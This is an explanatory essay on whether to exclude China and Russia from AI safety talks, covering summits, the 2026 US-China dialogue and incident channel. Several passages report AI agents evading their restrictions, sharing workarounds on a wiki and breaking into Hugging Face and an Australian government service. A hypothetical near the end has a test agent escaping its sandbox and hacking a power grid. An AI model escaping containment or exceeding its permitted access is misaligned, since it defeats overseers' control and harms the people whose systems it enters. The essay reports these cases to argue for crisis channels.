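# Excluding adversary states from AI safety talks: sanction or lost channel

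## AI safety talks between rival states and who has been left out

AI safety talks are meetings in which governments, or experts close to them, discuss how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Most take place between allies and raise little difficulty. Talks with adversary states, which a government treats as hostile or as strategic rivals, are more difficult. For the United States and Britain, these states have mainly been China and Russia. A government in a dispute with such a state can exclude it from the talks as punishment, or keep talking because it believes an AI accident in either country could hurt both. Some would admit the rival to certain meetings and exclude it from others.

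Most of the evidence on what exclusion achieves comes from the Cold War, when governments had to decide whether to exclude adversaries from talks on nuclear weapons and warships. The AI record only begins in 2023, and its latest entries, from the autumn of 2026, are each a few sentences long.

### What each kind of talk needs from the other side

Talks on AI safety come in four kinds, and they ask very different things of a rival.

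Summits require the least of rival states. Ministers or heads of government meet for a day or two, usually with company executives and researchers, and publish a declaration at the end. A rival need only send a delegation and, ideally for the host, sign the declaration. But a seat at a summit is also a sign of status, so arguments about exclusion tend to be about summits rather than lower-profile and possibly more useful meetings.

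An incident channel is an agreed route by which one state tells another of a serious AI malfunction, theft or misuse. The model is the hotline, a direct line for crises that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Both are risk-reduction channels, standing contacts that help rivals prevent accidents and misreadings without trying to settle their disputes. An incident channel needs someone on the receiving end with the authority to take a message at any hour, and some shared idea of which events to report. The hardest requirement is that each side be willing to report something embarrassing to a government that may exploit it. The two sides don't need goodwill or political agreement, but both must take part, so excluding the rival means having no channel.

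Technical exchange is contact between experts of rival states on safety methods, with or without sharing the technology itself. In AI, they might discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or how to contain it during the test. The other side has to let its experts speak frankly, and each government has to believe the methods will make the rival's systems safer without making them much stronger. Some sharing can be one-way, since a laboratory that publishes a testing method shares it with everyone, including states not invited to the talks.

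Verification, which means checking that a state does what it has agreed to do, requires the most from the states involved. To verify a limit on the size of training runs, for example, each side would ultimately need access to the other's sites, chips or records to confirm what happens in its data centres. Washington and Beijing have announced no such limit, so work on verification is for now about what an inspector would measure and how to measure it without exposing secrets. A state can do much of that research alone, but it needs contact with its rival to find out what the rival would accept.

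Any of these talks may produce confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices that make military or technical activity easier to interpret correctly, such as giving notice before a missile test. The talks can be held between officials (track 1) or between private experts from the same countries (track 2). Track 2 is especially useful when a government has closed track 1, because private experts can keep meeting without a minister having to defend the meeting.

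### Exclusion and its look-alikes

A government can exclude a state from talks by not inviting it, by suspending talks with it or by removing it from a forum, as the other G8 members did to Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea.

Downgrading is milder. The talks go ahead, but one side reduces their rank, ceremony or scope to show displeasure. The Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 seems to provide a small example. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, described Xi Jinping going to the airport to greet Donald Trump. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, whose remarks on Taiwan had soured relations with Beijing the year before, kept her seat at the summit but landed without any welcoming ceremony.

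In self-withdrawal, a state chooses to stay away from talks or walk out of them. China did this in July 2024, when it suspended arms control consultations with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. This was also linkage, which means making talks on one matter depend on a state's conduct in another. A state's absence has the same effect on accident prevention whether it withdrew or was excluded. The policy question is different, however, because a government can reverse its own decision to exclude a rival but can only wait for a rival that left to come back.

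States are also excluded for different reasons, which public argument often conflates. Exclusion is a diplomatic sanction when it withdraws contact or status to punish a state or change its conduct. But a host may also leave a state out because it fears espionage, or because it wants a small group of like-minded governments that can agree quickly. The network of government AI safety institutes that the United States convened in San Francisco in November 2024, without China, was at least partly such a group. The law may also forbid contact. Since 2011, a clause in US spending bills known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from bilateral cooperation with China without special clearance, so a NASA official who declines a Chinese invitation is following the law, not expressing displeasure.

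One way to tell the reasons for exclusion apart is to ask what would get the state back in. A punished state can return by changing its conduct, or by waiting until the other states tire of punishing it. If the state was excluded to protect secrets, the host has to take the sensitive items off the agenda, and better conduct elsewhere makes little difference. A legal bar lasts until the legislature lifts it. Governments often have mixed motives and announce whichever one sounds best, so the test will not always give a clear answer. The distinction still matters for judging results, because an exclusion meant to prevent spying should be judged by whether secrets leaked, and a punishment by whether the rival's behaviour improved.

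### Bletchley: China at half the programme

Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and Rishi Sunak's government invited China. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing regards AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and that Britain should work on the technology with its allies. Sunak publicly argued that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

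Truss objected to inviting China because she held that its purposes made it the wrong partner. On that view, no change of conduct short of a change of regime would earn it an invitation, so she was not quite calling for a punishment that would end once China did some particular thing. Sunak did not claim that China was trustworthy, and his argument would apply equally to a thoroughly untrustworthy state that was good at AI.

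Before the Bletchley summit, the press reported that British officials were considering letting the Chinese delegation attend only half the programme. This would have looked like a downgrade, but the reported motive was concern about spying. What happened was fairly close to that plan. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, attended, and China joined the United States, the European Union and others in the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm and that states should cooperate on the risk. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release. So the first summit in the series already involved China in describing the danger but not in the arrangement for examining the models.

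### Russia's absence

Russia took no part in the Bletchley summit. Sunak's argument for inviting China did not apply to Russia, which was not a leading AI power. Britain was also sanctioning Russia at the time over the invasion of Ukraine. Either reason would have been enough to exclude it, so Bletchley is a poor test of exclusion as punishment.

The military AI summits are a clearer case of exclusion. The Netherlands held the first summit on responsible military use of AI in The Hague in February 2023, a year into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024. Press accounts described Russia as uninvited and connected this with the war. China attended both summits. It endorsed the call to action from The Hague but declined to endorse the longer blueprint from Seoul. China and the United States both attended the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain,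 in February 2026, but neither signed the closing document.

The evidence on Russia is weaker for the civilian summits that followed Bletchley. Russia did not sign the ministerial statement from Seoul in May 2024 or the statement from Paris in February 2025. Its absence could mean that the host did not invite it, that it declined an invitation, or that it attended and disliked the text. The United States and Britain attended the Paris summit without signing, and China took part in Seoul without signing there. India, which hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, never joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so it may not have followed European practice on invitations.

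Russia meanwhile kept its seat at the United Nations, where no host chooses who attends. In late 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a General Assembly resolution on military AI, and Russia and North Korea voted against it. Russian diplomats prefer the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which work by consensus, so Russia can block proposals it dislikes. Russia had resisted new rules on autonomous weapons for years before the first of the summits that left it out, so its vote is only weak evidence that the exclusion made it less cooperative.

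### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks when they met in California the previous November. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry led China's, which included several technical and industrial ministries.

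The two governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans called the discussion candid and constructive, and said they had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, meaning mainly the export controls on advanced chips, and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. Each delegation brought a grievance to a meeting about shared risk, but neither made settling it a condition of attending, so this was not linkage. No second round took place before Biden left office.

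Biden and Xi did produce one result that year. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covers only that decision, not the warning systems and data analysis a president would rely on when making it, and it included no way to check compliance. Its strength, particularly compared with the claims of 2026, is that both governments published it in nearly the same words.

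### The September 2026 agreement

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The AI arrangements that had a name and a date came with the Washington visit, and officials had prepared them in trade talks the weekend before. On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). "First" must mean first under that mechanism, because the two sides had already discussed AI in Geneva. The dialogue within the trade consultations probably also explains why the texts published two days later refer to a "next" exchange under a supposedly new dialogue.

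The timing of the announcement confused some observers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House released the news late that night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its version on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the passages from both, which differ slightly.

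| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agree on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
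| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The difference in name is the most visible and probably matters least. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a replacement for "AI", a term he dislikes, so the scope is presumably the same on both sides, even though in technical writing superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human being. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House as saying that the two governments had agreed to use the new term. But China's State Council wrote "AI", and so did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), issued the same day.

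The American text describes the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese text describes it as something the parties have agreed to establish. Both texts say the governments agreed to establish the incident channel, but neither defines an incident or mentions verification or military uses of AI.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the two sides had also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The same summit extended the trade truce by two months and carried forward a plan to cut tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods. The AI dialogue thus grew out of trade talks, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, did much of the work on the channel. This link helps because trade officials on both sides meet often and have things to offer each other, but it also puts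 the safety talks at risk if the trade talks collapse.

Beijing did not treat its bilateral dialogue with Washington as sufficient. When a journalist asked whether the dialogue could serve as a framework for governing AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that China upholds the United Nations as the main channel and is also willing to maintain exchanges with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials had taken the same position in Geneva two years earlier. This position matters for exclusion because Washington could not easily shut China, Russia or anyone else out of a United Nations process.

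### What the November session was supposed to do

The September texts left the contents of the dialogue open. Someone connected with the Chinese negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account belonging to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account reported this in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a piece on what the November session would discuss.

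The piece also proposes an agenda. The two sides would have to agree on how to classify AI risks and on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control over a model. They would then settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. The last item is striking in a Chinese outlet of this kind, because penalizing a failure to report requires some way of detecting it, which is a form of verification. The piece also calls for bringing the subject to more countries. None of this is an official position, though the account is unlikely to have published anything Beijing found objectionable.

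Bessent gave the American view on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Neither September text had mentioned technical exchange, and Britain had covered roughly the same subject without China on the second day at Bletchley. In the same speech, Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

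On the Monday of the week in which the presidents met, the Commerce Department took new steps to restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. American policy in late 2026 therefore excludes China from hardware while including it in talks. A government can both "engage" and "isolate" China on AI in the same week, with some of the same officials defending both, though people who use these terms often miss this.

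### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and he ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version covers much more than the second, because a missile defence system that picks its own targets makes military decisions by the minute, and few of them amount to a major operation.

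The Chinese account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. The readout does not mention military decisions. Xi's sentence is compatible with what Bessent described, and diplomats often agree on more than they publish, but the readout presents it as his own appeal rather than a joint commitment. The 2024 Lima statement covers much less than Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement, but it is much better documented. Until the two governments publish a common text, the Shenzhen agreement is best treated as one participant's account of a conversation.

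Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, where the three presidents held what the Chinese hosts called the first meeting among the leaders of their countries. Russia had spent more than three years outside the military AI summits and Bletchley, and the meeting did not change its position on AI. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons, none of which mentions AI. The three countries promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026) reported that Putin offered to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance, but the declaration does not include his offer.

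Some coverage was unclear about what had been agreed. *ترامب* (2026), from the United Arab Emirates newspaper Emarat Al Youm, has a headline in which Trump declares that the Shenzhen summit agreed on controls for AI, but the story opens with his praise for the three-way meeting. The summit's declaration contains no such controls. If Trump meant something specific, it was most likely the understanding with Xi that Bessent described.

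The three-way summit also drew unusually plain statements about the dispute over exclusion. "No peace was ever forged by declining opportunities for engagement," Trump told the other two before the journalists left the room. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank, told Reuters that Putin had come away with "credibility and escape from pariah status". Both remarks can be true, because a meeting may be necessary to reduce a danger and may also reward a government that others are trying to punish. Putin gained that reward without making any commitment on Ukraine.

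It is unclear whether the AI dialogue has met since September. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the session as due. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think-tank, advertised a public discussion for 23 November titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the dialogue should take up next, still said it was set for November. No report of a session had appeared by 5 December. The session may have been delayed, or it may equally have taken place quietly in Shenzhen. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting there would advance the dialogue, but neither government mentioned a separate session afterwards.

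The public record also lacks any joint text on military AI from Shenzhen, the names of the officials who will lead the dialogue, and the working rules of the incident channel, including who would staff it. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Putin has said he would consider attending.

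## The case for exclusion as punishment

The fullest published case against AI safety talks with China is *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), by Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think-tank. It appeared in Force Distance Times two months before the Geneva round of May 2024 and argues that cooperation with Beijing should be "earned, not assumed". Some of its arguments treat exclusion as a penalty for what China has done, while others, such as the fear of spying, would justify excluding even a rival with a clean record.

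### A seat as something to withhold

If a government gets a seat whatever it does, it has no reason to change anything in order to get one. De la Bruyère and Picarsic therefore want Washington to work with worthwhile partners and punish untrustworthy ones, and they list the undertakings they think Beijing has broken. China says it abides by the United Nations sanctions on North Korea, some of which it voted for, yet the G7, the European Union and three other countries asked it in vain to stop helping sanctioned fuel reach the North. It makes climate pledges while building coal plants. It also withheld critical information in the first weeks of Covid-19. (They add that the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory with American funding. That is still in dispute, but the complaint about withheld information doesn't depend on it.)

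The Covid example is the most relevant to AI. An incident channel relies on a government to report an embarrassing accident quickly to people who may use the information against it, and Beijing's record of prompt reporting in early 2020 was poor.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, voiced the same distrust after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and would be "very wary" of an AI channel. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, so the doubts did not follow party lines. By September, 17 senators had asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on guardrails for the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

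The usual objection to exclusion is that the country withholding a safety channel loses it too. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said in November that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do" (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

### The message to other governments

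Exclusion can also be meant to deter other governments. If a government invades its neighbour and its diplomats are still included in all international talks, other governments thinking of doing the same will conclude that the penalty is light. On this view, cutting contact with Russia could be worthwhile even if it never changed Russian policy, as long as it made another government hesitate.

Western governments acted on this reasoning in 2022. On 22 February, as Russian troops moved into eastern Ukraine, Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, cancelled a meeting with Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, saying it no longer made sense now that the invasion was beginning. Washington also suspended its regular talks with Moscow on nuclear stability. On 3 March the other seven members of the Arctic Council, which Russia was chairing, stopped attending its meetings. In a joint statement,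 they cited Russia's violation of sovereignty and territorial integrity, principles they said had long underpinned the council's work. The council handles issues such as oil spills and search and rescue, so these governments gave up contact on shared dangers, much as a government would by leaving AI safety talks.

However, a cancelled safety meeting is a minor penalty compared with financial sanctions and arms deliveries, which will probably matter more to another government considering an invasion. The governments that cut contact also made exceptions where an accident could hurt them. On 1 March 2022, for example, the Pentagon opened a line to the Russian defence ministry to prevent accidental clashes.

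### Pedrozo on an unearned status

Pete Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who taught law at the Naval War College, explained in detail how a safety agreement can reward the wrong party. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 had set rules for American and Soviet warships and military aircraft operating near each other, and by 2012 several retired admirals wanted a similar agreement with China. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo (2012) opposed one with China, although he accepted that the agreement with the Soviets had worked.

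Pedrozo argues that the 1972 agreement raised the Soviet navy's status. The Soviet Union had always counted as a land power, and the agreement gave its navy a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which the Red Army lacked. Pedrozo considered the Soviet fleet a real global rival, but not the Chinese navy of 2012, which by his count had 75 large surface warships to America's 102 and no aircraft carriers to America's 11. In his view, an agreement with China to make encounters safer would oblige the US Navy to treat the Chinese navy as an equal. The prestige might then win the Chinese navy a bigger share of the defence budget, of which it already took more than a third, and this could fund more ships.

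He also argued that China had not earned such an agreement. In 2001 it promised to notify Japan before doing marine research in Japanese waters, but it routinely failed to do so. In 2002 it signed a declaration with its South-East Asian neighbours promising restraint in the South China Sea. Pedrozo lists about a dozen incidents that he considers violations, from warning shots at Filipino fishing boats to the cutting of a Vietnamese survey ship's cable. The United States and China already had a forum for safety at sea, set up under a 1998 agreement, but according to Pedrozo, Chinese officials used its meetings to protest against arms sales to Taiwan and American surveillance near the Chinese coast.

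Most of the ships that harassed American vessels between 2005 and 2009 belonged to Chinese civilian agencies, and in 2009 cargo ships and fishing trawlers took over some of the harassment. An agreement between navies would not have covered any of them. An AI agreement could have the same gap, because companies are responsible for most of the conduct that Washington complains of.

Parts of Pedrozo's case are weaker now than when he made it. The Chinese navy has three carriers and more warships than the American one, and it got them without the agreement. Withholding recognition did not limit the budget, and the claim that China had not earned equal treatment at sea would be hard to make today. Two of his reasons are also in tension. He feared that an agreement would flatter China by treating it as a peer of the Soviet Union, but also that it would sour relations by casting China as a Cold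 War enemy. The complaint about the 1998 forum is more convincing, because it is based on how Chinese officials behaved in actual safety talks.

He wanted both navies to use the existing forum properly and follow the international collision rules. He objected to rewarding China with a new agreement while it ignored the old ones, but he did not propose cutting contact.

Status is also harder to withhold in AI than it was at sea. Bessent called the United States and China the "AI superpowers" in a May 2026 television interview, so China had that recognition before the dialogue existed.

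### Spying and theft

One argument for exclusion is that adversaries gain intelligence from talks. Experts who explain how they test a model reveal something about how it works, and the other side learns who the experts are and what worries them. Blumenthal thought an AI channel would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

De la Bruyère and Picarsic cite the American company Westinghouse as a precedent. A 2006 agreement made its AP1000 reactor central to China's nuclear programme. Over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from the company, and by 2020 China had its own state-owned competitor. But Westinghouse was in China to supply reactors, and states can discuss how to contain a model during testing without sharing anything comparable.

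Truss cited a similar precedent in her 2023 letter to Sunak. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) quotes her as saying that Britain's decision to strip the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks should have guided the invitations to Bletchley. The comparison is weak on security, since Huawei's equipment carried British traffic every day, whereas a delegate sees only what the host chooses to show. It works better as a statement of the principle that Britain should consider governments' aims when choosing partners for a sensitive technology.

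Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, would go much further than keeping officials apart. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from his office, describes a 2025 bill that would ban trade in AI technology with China and bar American companies from doing AI research there or with Chinese companies. The two governments could still talk, because the bill is about companies, but joint work on safety testing might well count as research. In April 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the bill as proposed but not enacted (*Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, 2025).

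Former American officials answered in July 2026 that both sides would gain intelligence from talks, which would show Washington where Beijing was advancing and where it was vulnerable (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

### The distillation accusation

Supporters of exclusion gained a new grievance on 8 September 2026, when three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The firms allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale and the evasion. They say the firms have obtained billions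 of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024, partly through a grey market of intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. They also say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* reports that Anthropic had already publicly attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to at least three large Chinese developers.

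Distillation has one advantage over the war in Ukraine or the status of Taiwan as a ground for punishment. It concerns AI itself, so a government that suspended AI talks over it would not have to explain the connection. Tying the conduct to the state is difficult, however. The agencies say the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that Beijing ordered the campaigns. Punishing Beijing therefore assumes that it could stop the firms and chooses not to. That is plausible given how closely the party supervises large technology companies, but the agencies would have to show more than awareness to establish it.

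Beijing called the distillation accusation "groundless". Twelve days after it appeared, Bessent announced that the AI dialogue was going ahead. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quoted George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, who thought that later meetings could take up distillation.

The agencies' three immediate recommendations were for American companies to detect suspicious use, degrade the answers they give suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another. The agencies did not ask for exclusion. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China and one of Beijing's harshest critics in Congress, had backed a similar response in April. The committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* records his promise of tighter export controls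 and legal limits on distillation. Both responses target the firms' access to the models, which the firms did not get through diplomacy. The campaigns the agencies describe ran mostly in the two years after Geneva, when the two governments held no official AI safety talks.

### Concessions, delay and divided allies

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that in 2024 Washington sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. His account omits the technical ministries in China's delegation, but the complaint is on record. Two months before the Geneva talks, de la Bruyère and Picarsic predicted that Beijing would offer cooperation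 on safety in return for looser controls, break any resulting agreement, and then demand more for complying in future.

Pedrozo expected the same at sea. In negotiations in the 1970s, Soviet diplomats asked for a minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft, which would have hampered American surveillance, and the Americans refused. He doubted that a later delegation would be as firm with China, which wanted the surveillance to stop altogether.

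An adversary may also use talks to separate a government from its allies. In 1954 the Soviet Union proposed a European security treaty that would have made the United States only an observer, and Western governments rejected it largely because they saw it as an attempt to break up NATO. No state has made such a proposal in AI safety talks so far.

A host can answer most of this by keeping trade off the agenda. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the talks need to be insulated from the wider economic contest. The September agreement did not provide that insulation, because it came out of the trade talks. McGuire would also rather narrow the talks than refuse them. He favours a dialogue limited to safety, along with "maximum pressure" through export controls.

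An adversary can only delay rules that the other side wants to make. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that, before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

### Stricter rules among friends

Truss wanted Britain to work on AI with its allies, and de la Bruyère and Picarsic want "democratic, market actors" to set the norms. Both positions rest on the practical claim that a group that must satisfy its most reluctant member will agree on little, so leaving that member out allows stricter terms sooner. The second day at Bletchley, when a smaller group met without China, fits this claim fairly well.

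Strict terms agreed without adversary states bind only the states that were willing to accept them, and the danger may come from a state left outside. Friendly states also don't always agree. In 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, which China signed.

### What the case depends on

Exclusion works as a punishment only if the target wants to take part. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes Beijing as seeking an equal place in setting AI standards, and McGuire says it has long sought a safety dialogue. Yet China walked out of arms control consultations in 2024 over Taiwan. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. The threat of exclusion is therefore likely to be more effective for a conference that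 writes standards than for an incident line.

The punishing government must also be able to wait. If it needs the talks within a year or two, the excluded state can hold out until it gets its seat back. Washington seems to have time, judging by McGuire's figures. He puts China eight months behind in AI and believes that tighter export controls could widen the gap to eighteen months or two years. But he also says that the hacking abilities of AI models double every four months. At that rate, they would grow more than twentyfold in both countries during an eighteen-month wait.

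Finally, the shared danger has to be small, or each country has to be able to deal with it alone. Imran Khalid points out in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer had any part in two of the year's most alarming incidents. In the spring, OpenAI's agents used a defunct German software wiki as a message board, where they posted some 18,000 times and shared ways around their restrictions. In July, nearly 700 of the company's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Khalid sees this as a reason to drop the grievances and negotiate, but a supporter of exclusion can argue from the same facts that if the accidents are American, Washington can prevent them by regulating OpenAI and needs nothing from Beijing. That argument doesn't cover accidents in Chinese laboratories. Without a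 channel, Washington would learn of those only through its own intelligence or from the damage.

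## The case for keeping risk-reduction channels open

An accident in a Chinese AI laboratory could hurt Americans whether or not Beijing deserves a place in safety talks, so supporters of open channels judge a channel by how it benefits the government that keeps it open. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol, according to *MAD problem*. Jake Sullivan, who worked to preserve the American lead in AI as Biden's national security adviser, writes in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense competition makes diplomacy essential.

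Supporters of open channels also argue that a channel is most valuable when relations are at their worst. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes this argument in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Governments that distrust each other may have little time or information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, so an accident can trigger retaliation. Allies would probably presume a mistake and call each other. A government that suspends contact during a quarrel loses the channel when its rival is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

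### An escaped agent in a foreign power grid

EconoTimes reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and nobody took the intrusion for an act of war, but a rival state could interpret a similar accident as one.

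Suppose an American company is testing how well a new model can hack. Its engineers put an AI agent in a sealed copy of a network and tell it to capture a file. Without anyone telling it to, the agent finds a flaw in the seal, reaches the internet and breaks into the control network of an electricity company in eastern China, looking for anything that might help with its task. It copies passwords and leaves itself a way back in.

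At first, the only record of the agent's escape is in the company's logs, which perhaps nobody reads until morning, and the US government doesn't know about it. Chinese engineers find a fast, skilful intruder connecting from American servers to a system that holds little worth stealing. A foreign military preparing to cause a wartime blackout would leave much the same traces. The best evidence that this is an accident is the task the company's engineers gave the agent and the agent's record of its own steps, and both are in the United States.

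| | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing can tell | That an intruder from American servers is in the grid | Also when the agent escaped and which addresses it used, which Chinese engineers can compare with their own logs |
| Beijing cannot tell | Whether anyone ordered the intrusion, or whether more will follow | Whether Washington is honest about the intent |
| Washington can tell | Whatever the company reports | Also where the agent went and what it touched, if Beijing shares its logs |
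| Washington cannot tell | Whether Beijing has noticed, and what it makes of the intrusion | Whether Beijing believes the explanation |

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might take the response for an attack. In this example, a Chinese defensive system could disable the American servers that the agent came from. American officials who haven't heard about the escape would see an unprovoked attack on an American company, and each government would believe the other had struck first.

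In *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a September 2026 Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, Jiang proposes a military hotline on which a government could explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" may be the most useful of these messages, because a government can send it truthfully within minutes. Beijing could also use the line first to ask whether Washington knows about the intruder, which might be how Washington finds out.

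If an escaped AI agent got into a power grid, Beijing would probably have hours or days to decide how to respond, because gaining access does no damage by itself. It might have only minutes if the agent reached a nuclear command network. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants both countries to let only humans decide to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on such systems. That rule would not stop an escaped agent, but it would give the victim some reason to suspect a malfunction.

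No message can prove intent, because a government that had ordered an attack could send the same one. The receiving side can check only the technical details, and it will trust the rest more if earlier reports turned out to be true. The channel also has to be fast. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the existing telephone line between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They propose a dedicated civilian channel instead.

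If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American water utility, Washington would have to guess why unless Beijing could explain. The United States therefore has a use for the channel both to explain incidents caused by American agents and to receive explanations of those caused by Chinese ones.

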